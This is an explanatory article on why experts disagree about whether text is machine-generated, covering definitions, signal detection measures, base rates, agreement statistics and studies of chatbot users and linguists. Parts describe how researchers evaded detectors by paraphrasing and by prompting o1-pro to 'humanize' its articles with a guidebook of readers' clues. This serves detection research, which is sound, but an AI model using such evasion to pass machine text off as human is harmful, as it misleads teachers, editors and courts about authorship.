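# Why expert judgments about whether text is machine generated disagree

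## What a verdict on machine-written text claims, and how disagreement is measured

Machine-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced, in whole or in some stated part. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, teachers, editors, courts and prize juries have had to decide whether an essay, a legal document or a novel is machine-generated, usually from little more than the words. Some use a detector, which is software that scores a text for signs of machine authorship. Others trust their own reading, or that of someone who claims expertise, such as a linguist or a heavy user of chatbots. These experts often reach opposite verdicts.

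The experiments on human readers look contradictory too. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies in which people tried to separate machine-made text, images or voices from human ones, and in 17 of them the researchers doubted that people do any better than guessing. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports the same for ordinary readers judging news text, and *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites an experiment in which trained applied linguists failed with research abstracts. Yet in one of Ramos's 30 studies, two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy program judged personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that the majority vote of five frequent chatbot users misjudged 1 of 300 articles.

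Part of the contradiction comes from how Ramos tested whether a result beats chance. Ramos drew a confidence interval around each accuracy figure and took the number of raters as the sample size, however many texts each rater read. Two raters who are right every time then get an interval from about 34% to 100%, which includes 50%, so their result does not pass. The two admissions raters fail the test for this reason, as do two poetry critics who both spotted a machine's poem. Only 2 of the 24 estimates for text pass. That caution makes sense for estimating how raters in general would do, but it is a poor guide to whether these particular raters could tell machine text from human text, and the admissions pair almost certainly could. So there is a real gap between most readers in these studies, who guess, and a few who hardly err.

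### What "machine-generated" covers

The readers have not all been answering the same question. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024) arranges the ways of producing text with a model by how much a person contributes. At one extreme, a user asks for a story and the model determines both content and form. A user can also supply a headline or a message and leave the rest to the model. In other cases, the model paraphrases, summarizes, translates or polishes existing content. At the other extreme, a person corrects a machine's draft, or the two write alternate sections.

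A text has mixed authorship when a person and a language model both worded it, whether by continuation, insertion or editing. *Unibuc* (2026), a paper by a team that competed in the 2025 task of PAN, a text forensics competition, describes the six classes the organizers used. These were fully human text, human openings that a model continued, human text that a model polished, machine text that a person edited, machine text that someone altered to hide its origin, and documents that interweave human and machine writing with no clear boundary.

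Published definitions differ on which texts in this range count as machine generated. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects several. Crothers and colleagues (2023) include any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", so a person's essay counts once a model has corrected its commas. Wu and colleagues include only cohesive, grammatical and pertinent content from a language model, which, read strictly, excludes a model's gibberish. Geng and Poibeau add that detectors in practice target something narrower than any of these definitions, the kind of text that models produce in response to the most common and direct prompts.

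Two people can agree on every fact about how a text was produced and still disagree about whether it is machine-generated. Suppose a chemist drafts a paper in Portuguese and asks a model to translate it into English. A linguist who looks at the phrasing correctly calls it machine-generated, because the model chose every English word. The chemist's editor calls the paper human-written, because the claims, their order and the examples are all the chemist's.

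Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, sorted the definitions researchers use and added two of their own, for a total of seven. Five depend on a text's history, meaning who typed or generated each word. The other two depend on resemblance, so a passage counts as human if its word sequences occur in a reference corpus (a collection of known writing), whoever produced the passage. To see how much the choice of definition matters, they had 99 people write with a language model at hand and logged every edit by person and model. In the average text, the model had produced about 51% of the words, and authorship switched between person and model about 23 times.

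For a text like that, the verdict depends on the sampling unit, which is the stretch of text that gets a single verdict, and on the share of model wording the judge requires. A judge who asks whether at least half of the document came from a model will say yes. Another who requires 60% will say no, and a third who labels each sentence will mark some as machine-written and others as human-written. Researchers often don't state the share they require. In two of the data sets that Dycke and colleagues examined, every document was labeled machine-generated, including some that contained no model wording.

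The same detector can look good or bad depending on the definition. Pangram, a commercial product, wrongly flagged 34% of human sentences when a sentence counted as machine-generated if a model had worded at least half of it. Dycke and colleagues then excused model-worded sentences that came from requests for language polishing, as a university might, so that those sentences now counted as human. The share of wrong flags rose to 60%, although Pangram's output was the same. (They counted Pangram's "mixed" label as "machine", which can only push both figures up.)

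Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked separately who had a text's ideas and who wrote its prose, since a person can write up a model's plot and a model can write up a person's argument. Their benchmarks count a person's text as machine prose once a model has edited it, however lightly; in one data set the lightest edit changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only past a certain amount of editing. Because the two rules label the same documents differently, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on that class.

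Schnell, a mathematical scientist, discloses in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for the essay and generated portions of early drafts, that he then rewrote most sections, and that another model occasionally edited his language. The essay is machine-generated under Crothers and colleagues' definition, but probably human-written under a rule that counts text as machine-generated only if most of its wording comes from a model.

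Schnell also separates four claims that people attach to a verdict, each stronger than the one before: the passage resembles machine prose, a model produced it, a particular student used a model, and the student broke a rule. The last is the strongest because the rule may have allowed a grammar tool. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and style alone cannot establish the last. Two experts may therefore agree that a passage resembles machine prose but disagree about what the student did.

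### Who counts as an expert

The meaning of "expert" has varied as much as that of "machine-generated". The expert readers in the studies that Ramos reviewed include spine surgeons, oral surgeons, psychotherapists, university lecturers and English instructors. Most of them know a subject or a genre very well, but surgical training doesn't cover the patterns in language models' writing. Knowing what makes a good personal statement may not help a reader tell whether ChatGPT wrote it, because ChatGPT's may be good too.

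Linguists have explicit knowledge of how language works, and native speakers have a sense of what people actually say. Forensic analysts compare a disputed document with the known writing of a suspected author, a skill developed to distinguish one person's writing from another's. Heavy chatbot users may have long exposure but no credentials. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) combined several of these qualifications to estimate the best that people can do, recruiting 19 native speakers, from master's level to postdoctoral researchers, who all worked on language models.

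Researchers who disagree about whether experts can identify machine-written text have often tested different sorts of people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) contrasts accuracy of 50–52% across six experiments (4,600 participants) with high accuracy among people who use language models daily for writing. It leaves open whether readers who use Amazon reviews to accuse books of being machine-written are recognizing something real or imagining it.

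### Skill and reluctance

Describing a judge's record takes two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-generated texts that the judge calls machine-generated. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the judge calls machine-generated. Medical papers call the TPR "sensitivity", which has a different meaning below.

The share of machine texts that judges recognize is misleading without the share of human texts they wrongly call machine-made, and vice versa. One study in Ramos's review found that instructors of English recognized machine translations into Arabic only 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from coin flips. If they also called 28% of human translations machine-made, they had no skill at telling the two apart and a strong tendency to answer "human". If they called only 1% of human translations machine-made, they had a good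 deal of skill but were reluctant to call a text machine-made.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, distinguishes a judge's ability to recognize machine text from their willingness to say "machine". It assumes that each text gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. Impressions of human texts form a bell curve around one average, and impressions of machine texts form a bell curve with the same spread around a higher average. The judge says "machine" whenever the impression passes the judge's own threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between them. A judge with a higher c is more reluctant to say "machine".

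Neither quantity is visible directly, but the two rates give them away. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: z(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the center, that has a share p of the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Under the theory's assumptions z(TPR) equals d′/2 − c, and z(FPR) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

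d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] / 2

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The z values of these rates are 1.282 and −1.645, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. This judge is skilled and leans slightly toward answering "human". By comparison, participants in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) who had to tell GPT-4's responses from human ones reached a d′ of 1.36 in one task and 1.10 in another.

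A small real case shows why the separation is useful. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Fool the Match?*, gave two plastic surgeons, both recently retired from a residency selection committee, 22 personal statements, half of them by GPT-4. Both surgeons had a TPR of 63.6%, or 7 of 11. Surgeon A wrongly accused 2 of the 11 human applicants and Surgeon B accused 5. That works out to a d′ of about 1.26 for A and 0.46 for B, with c at 0.28 and −0.12. B matched A's catch only by accusing more freely. With so few texts, three statements make the whole difference, so this is an illustration of the method and weak evidence about surgeons. (If the paper's "sensitivity" refers to spotting the human statements, d′ stays the same and the signs of c flip.)

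The formulas break down for a judge who never errs, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) added half a response to each count of "AI" answers and one to each total, so that a participant with no false accusations in 20 would get an FPR of 2.4%. The same experiment allowed the answer "Not sure" and left those answers out of d′, so its scores describe people only on the texts where they gave a definite answer.

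### From a verdict to a probability

The TPR and FPR are measured on texts whose origin is already known, so by themselves they do not give the probability that an expert who says "machine" is right. Bayes' rule connects them to that probability, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

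The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one account of authorship than under the other. When the evidence is a bare verdict of "machine", the ratio is TPR divided by FPR, which for the invented judge is 90/5, or 18. The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of machine-generated texts among all the texts that the judge could have faced. What comes out is the positive predictive value, the share of "machine" verdicts that are correct. For 10,000 texts:

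| Base rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. When machine texts are rare, even a 5% error rate on the many human texts produces far more false accusations than correct ones. Verdicts of "human" become more reliable as machine texts become rarer, and at a base rate of 1% only about one in a thousand is wrong.

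Experts seldom know the base rate, the share of texts that are machine generated, so they assume one, often without noticing. A lecturer who thinks that half of all essays come from chatbots and a colleague who thinks one in twenty do can give the same evidence the same weight and end up 95% sure and 49% sure. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how language models that judge German texts respond to base rates. One version of the prompt stated that 20% of the texts were by AI, and another that 80% were. These are odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, so an ideal judge's odds should rise sixteenfold on every text, and the paper compared the models' actual shift with that. People's expectations also seem to matter a great deal. Ramos's review includes a small study of 21 women, in which those who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it 85% of the time and those without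 the warning 52%.

A sensible judge who believes that machine texts are rare raises the threshold for calling a text machine-generated. At a base rate of 1%, the invented judge with a d′ of 2.93 makes the fewest errors overall when c is about 1.57. The TPR then drops to 46% and the FPR to about 0.1%, and 79% of accusations are correct, up from 15%. The strict and lenient versions of this judge are equally good at telling machine text from human text, but they would give opposite verdicts on about 44% of machine-generated texts.

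At low base rates, the share of accusations that are correct depends mostly on the FPR, and a tiny FPR is hard to measure. Desai and colleagues, who tested language models as judges of authorship, found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-generated texts and flagged only 1 of 9,687 English human documents. That gives a likelihood ratio above 9,000, so 99% of accusations would be correct at a base rate of 1%. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram labels human. If all those flags were mistakes and the TPR stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 194, and only about two in three accusations would be correct at the same base rate. Desai and colleagues point out that newer models may really have written some of the flagged articles, which nobody can check.

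An FPR is also hard to interpret without knowing whose writing was tested. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers and got an average FPR of 61.3%. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, so machine help made the essays look more human to the detectors. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. The two results are compatible because each describes one population of writers and one set of tools, and neither can be applied to a different classroom without further testing.

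Some error would remain even with perfect knowledge. Schnell imagines a judge who knows the exact probability of every possible text under human and under machine authorship, and who sees the two equally often. This judge always picks the likelier source and still has an error rate of half the overlap, which is the sum, over all possible texts, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the overlap is 20%, the lowest achievable error rate is 10%. A longer sample that includes the shorter one can never make this ideal judge worse and may help a lot, so an expert who reads a whole book has more to go on than one who reads a paragraph of it.

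### How much two judges agree

Raw agreement, the percentage of texts on which two judges give the same verdict, flatters judges who nearly always say the same thing. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement judges would reach if each assigned labels at their usual rate without reading the texts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes Fleiss' kappa, the version for larger panels, which estimates chance agreement by squaring the overall share of each label and summing the squares.

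Suppose two judges agree on 90 of 100 texts. If each flags 50 texts as machine generated, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.8, which most researchers would call strong. If each flags only 5, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, and kappa is about −0.05. In the second case, the 10 disagreements account for all 10 flags, so the judges never flagged the same text and agreed only on texts that neither flagged.

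The same pattern appears in real data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate the quality, not the authorship, of individual criticisms in peer reviews of published papers. A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time (kappa 0.28) and on whether it came with enough evidence 88.0% of the time (kappa 0.12). They agreed only 59.9% of the time on a three-level scale of significance, yet kappa was higher, at 0.31. Kim and colleagues attribute this to skewed labels, since most criticisms were correct and well supported. They prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82 and 0.86 for the two yes-or-no questions. But AC1 can mislead too, since it is about 0.89 for the invented judges who never accused the same text. It is safer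 to ask how often each judge said "machine" and how many of those accusations were of the same texts.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two judges with the same mistaken idea of machine prose will have a high kappa. In the studies discussed here, though, agreement and accuracy go together. The admissions raters who were right 97% and 99% of the time had a kappa of 0.92. Chen and colleagues' two surgeons had a kappa of 0.374, which corresponds to the same verdict on 15 of 22 statements.

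Experts may therefore disagree for four reasons, which the experiments, lawsuits and literary scandal below test. They may have judged different stretches of text or counted different kinds of machine help. One may know the language or the machine's habits better, which would give that expert a higher d′. They may assume different base rates. They may also require different amounts of evidence before saying "machine", a difference in c that can lead two equally able readers to disagree about the same page.

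## Nine readers and 300 articles: experience with chatbots and personal thresholds

The best evidence that some people can recognize machine-generated text comes from an experiment in which Russell and colleagues hired nine readers. Five of them, all frequent chatbot users, misjudged 1 of 300 articles when they voted together. The other four did little better than chance. But the five often disagreed with one another, and on one set of 30 machine-generated articles, two of them gave opposite verdicts on every article.

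### How the experiment worked

The readers were Upwork freelancers, all native speakers of English, and earned $2 per article. Each batch held 60 nonfiction articles. Thirty had appeared in American publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American, and a language model wrote the other thirty from the same titles and subtitles. The prompt also included the publication, the section and a word count, so that topic and length wouldn't reveal the source. Readers saw the articles in random order, without titles, and didn't know that they came in pairs. For each article they answered "human" or "machine", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and explained their answer in a paragraph. A batch took six to eight hours, and readers had a week to finish it, or longer if they needed it. Nobody told them which answers were wrong.

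The study had five rounds. GPT-4o wrote the machine articles for the first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those for the second. In the third, GPT-4o also paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence, a common way to evade detectors. The fourth used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering and came out during the study. For the fifth, Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to "humanize" its articles by avoiding the usual signs of machine authorship. They paid the five good readers $45 each to list the clues they look for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and put it in o1-pro's prompt along with human and machine articles from earlier rounds. The fifth batch was therefore designed to avoid the clues these particular readers looked for.

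All nine readers did the first round, and only the five did the rest.

### What the frequent users knew

In the first round, the four readers whom Russell and colleagues call non-experts had a TPR of 56.7% and an FPR of 51.7%, for a d′ of about 0.13. They labeled human-written articles as machine generated almost as often as they did machine-generated ones. The five frequent users had a TPR of 92.7% and an FPR of 4.0%, for a d′ of about 3.2. (The paper also gives this FPR as 3.3%, the average of the five readers' separate rates.) The criterion c was near zero for both groups, at −0.11 for the non-experts and 0.15 for the frequent users, so the groups differed greatly in skill but very little in their willingness to say "machine".

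The non-experts and the frequent users also reported similar confidence, averaging 4.03 and 4.39 respectively, so confidence would have given an editor very little help in choosing between two advisers. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that readers without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident, and that explicit feedback improved both readers' accuracy and their judgment of their own ability.

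The written explanations suggest where the non-experts went wrong. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, and they believed that people write more grammatically than models do, when the reverse is true. Like many lay readers, they also attributed neutral prose to AI, which led to many false accusations because news writing is deliberately neutral. The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". About 53% of their explanations over the five rounds mention vocabulary, and 36% mention sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three things. Grammar, a lack of originality, and quotations in which every expert sounds like the surrounding article are each mentioned in 22% to 25%. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories.

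The five successful readers used chatbots at least weekly and used them on prose. Most edited, proofread or wrote for a living, and one taught languages. Neither skill with words nor daily chatbot use was enough on its own. The non-experts included a professional writer, an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter and author, and someone in finance and operations who used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, though not for writing. Someone who edits chatbot drafts every week sees the same phrases recur whatever the subject, while a person who asks ChatGPT about budgets probably doesn't. The pattern makes sense, but nine people are too few to settle it.

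Experience can also change the threshold. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports that analysts who rarely used generative AI wrongly flagged 40.5% of real images, while daily users flagged only 18.5%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68.4% and 72.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. If half of the images were real, the daily users would also have caught fewer of the generated ones, about 63% against 77%, and most of the difference between the groups would be in threshold (c). In the experiment with articles, nearly all of the difference was in sensitivity (d′).

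Teaching the skill is harder than listing the clues. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which training raised people's accuracy on text by GPT-3, an older model, only to about 55%. Russell and colleagues gave the readers' guidebook to GPT-4o and had it judge the same 300 articles. Without the guidebook, it caught 71.3% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human ones. With the guidebook, those rates were 76.0% and 8.7%. Both pairs give a d′ of about 2.1, so the guidebook made GPT-4o readier to answer "machine" but no better at telling the two apart. On the humanized articles, it caught 1 of 30 with the guidebook and 2 of 30 without. Newer models do far better. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time.

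### Choosing the five

Russell and colleagues began with five readers of mixed backgrounds. One of them, who edited machine-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The team then recruited ten more people who had edited chatbot output, used chatbots often and had worked as editors or writers. These recruits first judged five articles that at least three of the original readers had misjudged. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the full batch of 60 articles. Four of those five reached the required 54 correct answers.

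The readers therefore qualified on the same scores that make up the first-round average, which probably inflates it a little. But luck can't fully explain that average. Someone flipping a coin would get 54 of 60 right about once in 20 billion attempts, and the five readers had average TPRs of 94.0% and 94.7% on the new articles in the second and third rounds, slightly higher than in the first.

The paper's title reads as a claim about frequent users in general, and the selection of readers undermines that claim. Six of the ten experienced candidates didn't qualify. The screening articles were unusually hard, so a person who failed on them might still be a good judge of ordinary ones, but nobody measured that. Russell's team say they were looking for the upper bound of human performance, which is the fairest way to read their figures.

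### Five good readers who disagree

The table gives each reader's TPR/FPR in percent. The paper calls the readers annotators and numbers them. The majority verdict is the one that at least three of the five gave. Both d′ and c come from the pooled rates.

| Machine articles | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 87 / 7 | 90 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
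| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 13 | 93 / 7 | 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 / 0 | 87 / 10 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 10 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| o1-pro | 97 / 7 | 90 / 10 | 17 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| o1-pro, humanized | 90 / 23 | 87 / 10 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| All 300 articles | 96.7 / 6.7 | 88.0 / 12 | 59.3 / 2 | 97.3 / 6 | 93.3 / 1.3 | 99.3 / 0 |
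| d′ | 3.34 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 3.49 | 3.72 | |
| c | −0.17 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.19 | 0.36 | |

Annotator 3 caught none of the 30 humanized articles, and Annotator 4 caught all of them. Annotator 4 also correctly labeled every human article in that batch, while Annotator 3 flagged one as machine generated. They disagreed on 31 of the 60 articles, and their agreement was no better than chance (kappa = −0.03).

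Their earlier record would have pointed an editor to the wrong one. Annotator 3 had the higher d′ over the first three rounds, about 3.4 against 2.9, mostly because Annotator 4 had accused more human writers. (These figures, and the others below for parts of the experiment, include the half-response adjustment from *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, since some of the counts are zero.)

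The change came with o1-pro, which used contractions and colloquial language. Annotator 3 took informality as proof of a human author. This reader's explanations never mentioned formality in the second and third rounds, but two thirds did in the fourth and 83% did in the fifth. The other readers also began to look for signs of human authorship when o1-pro was introduced, but they found better ones. For example, they often pointed out that human reporters keep writing "says", whereas the model uses "notes" and "explains".

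Annotator 3 flagged 1 article in 60 as machine-generated and, without feedback, could not find out that this was too few. Even a rough idea of the base rate would have helped, because half of each batch was machine-generated.

Annotator 2 had a smaller setback on Claude's articles, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%. Russell and colleagues explain that this reader relied on vocabulary more than the others did and had never used Claude, which tends to use different words. That explains the missed articles but doesn't obviously explain the nine false positives, since Claude didn't write the human articles. Perhaps a reader who can't find the familiar words starts to suspect other ones. The human articles in that batch may also have been harder to recognize as human, because Annotators 4 and 5 had their worst FPRs there too.

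### Threshold or skill

At first glance, the bottom rows of the table suggest that Annotators 2 and 3 are about equally good at telling machine text from human text, and that Annotator 3 just has a higher threshold for calling text machine generated. For Annotator 2, z(88%) is 1.175 and z(12%) is −1.175, so d′ is 2.35 and c is 0. For Annotator 3, z(59.3%) is 0.235 and z(2%) is −2.054, so d′ is 2.29 and c is 0.91.

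If that were the full explanation, it would matter to anyone relying on these annotators. A "machine" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 88/12, or about 7, when it comes from Annotator 2 and about 30 when it comes from Annotator 3. If 5% of the texts were machine generated, 28% of Annotator 2's "machine" verdicts would be correct, compared with 61% of Annotator 3's.

But pooling hides a large drop in Annotator 3's skill, with d′ falling from about 3.4 over the first three rounds to about 0.6 over the last two. The criterion c also rose, from 0.23 to 1.65, as if the reader had become far more cautious. That rise is largely because c is measured from the midpoint between the average human article and the average machine article, which moves down when machine text becomes more human-like. Measured from the average human article instead, Annotator 3's threshold was about 1.9 standard deviations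 up in the first three rounds and about 2.0 in the last two. The reader therefore seems to have kept requiring the same amount of evidence, which the o1-pro articles usually didn't contain, though this estimate rests on only three false accusations in 150 human articles.

Annotator 1 reacted to the humanized articles in the opposite way. This reader falsely accused 3 of 120 human authors in the first four rounds, then 7 of 30 in the fifth. The threshold fell from about 1.9 standard deviations above the average human article to about 0.7. The human articles probably did not cause the change, since the other four readers together accused 4 human authors in that round and 3 in the round before. Annotator 1 seems to have noticed that the signs of machine generation were getting fainter and accepted weaker evidence. This kept the TPR at 90% but led to more false accusations.

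Annotators 4 and 5 are a better example of two people with similar skill and different thresholds. Their d′ values are 3.49 and 3.72, but their c values are −0.19 and 0.36. Annotator 4 missed 4 of 150 machine articles and mislabeled 9 of 150 human ones, while Annotator 5 missed 10 and mislabeled 2. Annotator 4 would suit a magazine that mainly wants to avoid publishing machine text, and Annotator 5 would suit a university that mainly wants to avoid accusing innocent students. With counts this small, part of the difference may be chance.

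Ordinary readers may also differ in threshold. *Can Humans Tell?* had people rate news fragments on three sliders, from machine to human, from fake to legitimate, and by how familiar the topic was. The participants fell into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings whatever the text's origin, and "Believers", who gave high ones. The paper's main conclusion is that people cannot tell machine news from human news, but the evidence for it is thin. About 98% of the fragments were machine-generated, so only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments would have been of human text. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments would have produced more than 5,000 judgments.

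### Why the vote was almost never wrong

The five readers in the experiment with articles gave 140 wrong verdicts out of 1,500, and 55 of those came from Annotator 3 missing o1-pro articles. The majority verdict was wrong on one article.

A majority vote reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each err on 10% of articles. If their errors are independent, three or more of them err on the same article about 0.9% of the time. If they always err on the same articles, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single judge.

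The majority vote of the five readers was wrong on one of the 300 articles, about what we would expect if their errors were independent. Given each reader's error rates in each round, shown in the table, independent errors would produce about 1.3 wrong majority verdicts. If their 140 errors had overlapped as much as possible, the vote could have been wrong 17 times. With so few wrong votes, though, some overlap could easily go unnoticed.

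Russell and colleagues attribute the success of the vote to the variety of clues the annotators used. Only Annotator 1 noticed that models keep using the same names, and 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contain an Emily or a Sarah. Annotators 2 and 3 looked at grammar and lists of three, Annotator 4 at how an article flowed and how specific its details were, and Annotator 5 at whether the quotations sounded like speech. The vote misjudged only one article, an o1-pro piece about the search for a hidden planet in the solar system, and this error fits the explanation. Annotator 4 identified the article correctly, but the three readers who missed it had focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure and found too little to object to in either.

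A panel of five can outvote one reader like Annotator 3, but if three of the readers had trusted contractions in the same way, the vote would have missed every humanized article. A university gets much less from the vote of three examiners who all learned the same list of giveaway words than from the vote of three who look for different things. Voting also helps little when the judges have little skill. Five independent readers with the non-experts' accuracy of 52.5% would reach only about 55% by majority vote.

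Of the five detectors Russell's team tested, only Pangram matched the readers' vote. Its version for humanized text had a true positive rate of 99.3% and a false positive rate of 2.7%. Binoculars, an open-source detector, caught 2 of the 30 humanized articles.

### How far the result reaches

The articles were under 1,000 words, and professionals had written and edited the human ones. Russell and colleagues tested fiction only in a pilot, using stories from Reddit. They dropped it because many differences that readers spotted were superficial, such as abbreviations and words in capitals in the human stories. They also acknowledge that some of the published articles may contain AI edits. All the texts were in English, and native speakers of other languages may be better or worse at judging texts in their own.

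Half of the articles in every batch were machine-generated, a far higher share than most editors or teachers face. The panel's majority vote made no false accusations on 150 human articles, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. If only 1% of articles were machine-generated, a 2% false positive rate would make about two out of three accusations wrong. It would take thousands of human articles, far more than this experiment used, to tell whether the panel's rate is 2% or 0.2%.

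The models are also old. OpenAI released o1-pro in December 2024, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no published repeat of the experiment with current models and readers chosen for their experience. The closest study is larger but covers a different population. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them machine-generated. The readers were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly toward "human", while two detectors reached 88% on the same mix of texts. Accuracy varied with the genre, the model and the reader's characteristics. Practice within the study made almost no difference (0.1–0.2%), so a reader who starts out guessing will probably not match Annotator 4 by judging more texts.

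The April 2026 review by Ramos found a similar average, with accuracy weighted by sample size at 58% in studies of text meant to show its author's competence, such as application statements, academic manuscripts and essays. Across all 30 studies, people were most accurate with voices, less accurate with images and least accurate with text. In 17 studies, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people do better than chance. In six studies, with 916 participants, the researchers concluded that people can tell the difference, with accuracy from 61% to 100%. In the other seven, the researchers took no clear position.

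These averages don't conflict with the performance of the five frequent users, because they describe other readers. Ramos's review describes the readers in its text studies by profession, age or language, but never by how much they write with chatbots. The experiment with the 300 articles is not among its 30 studies. Ramos searched only the Scopus database, screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 results, and warns that the search may miss work from fast-moving computer science venues.

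Most of the studies also report one accuracy figure for all their readers together, which would hide an exceptional reader. In one study, 17 people who read medical school applications identified the authorship of personal statements with 56% accuracy. One perfect reader and 16 who average 53% would produce the same figure. A study of AI-generated faces in the same review looked at its 250 participants individually and found that some were consistently better than others.

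## Linguists, lecturers and ordinary readers: the reasons they give

The frequent chatbot users could say why an article looked machine-generated, and their verdicts were mostly right. Other readers can give reasons that are often just as sensible, but their verdicts are much less accurate. In *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?* (Casal and Kessler, 2023), 72 linguists judged whether research abstracts came from ChatGPT or from a person, and they were right 38.9% of the time.

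### Seventy-two linguists and eight abstracts

All 72 linguists belonged to the editorial boards of leading journals in applied linguistics, and 22 of them had reviewed at least ten manuscripts in the past year. Casal and Kessler took four abstracts from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 they made a counterpart to each by having GPT-4 summarize the article part by part and then write an abstract from the summaries. Each linguist judged four of the eight abstracts on a seven-point scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human", with "not sure" in the middle.

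The linguists recognized 44.1% of the human abstracts and 33.7% of the machine-generated ones. None of the 72 got all four right, although four or five would be expected to by chance. Nine got none right.

The scoring partly explains why this result looks worse than guessing. Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" as a wrong answer for both kinds of abstract, so someone who picked a point on the scale at random would be right only 43% of the time. Whether the linguists had any skill depends on how often they chose "not sure". If they chose it for 22% of the human abstracts, they called another 34% "AI", the same share as for the machine-generated abstracts, and d′ is 0. If they chose it less often, they were more likely to call a human abstract "AI" than one by GPT-4.

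ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Casal and Kessler made the abstracts, so the linguists had had little time to become familiar with its writing. Abstracts are also easy for a chatbot to write because they are short and formulaic, which is partly why Casal and Kessler chose them. The result can't show how the same linguists would do now.

Seven of the linguists then explained their verdicts in interviews. Casal and Kessler sorted the explanations into ten kinds and gave the success rates of the four most common:

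| Reason | Sign of a person | Sign of ChatGPT | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Ideas connect and read easily | Loose connections | 2 of 9 |
| Detail | Specific facts about the study | Vague or general statements | 2 of 7 |
| Voice | A familiar or individual tone | Not cited | 1 of 5 |
| Sentence quality | Well-made sentences | Odd phrasing | 3 of 5 |

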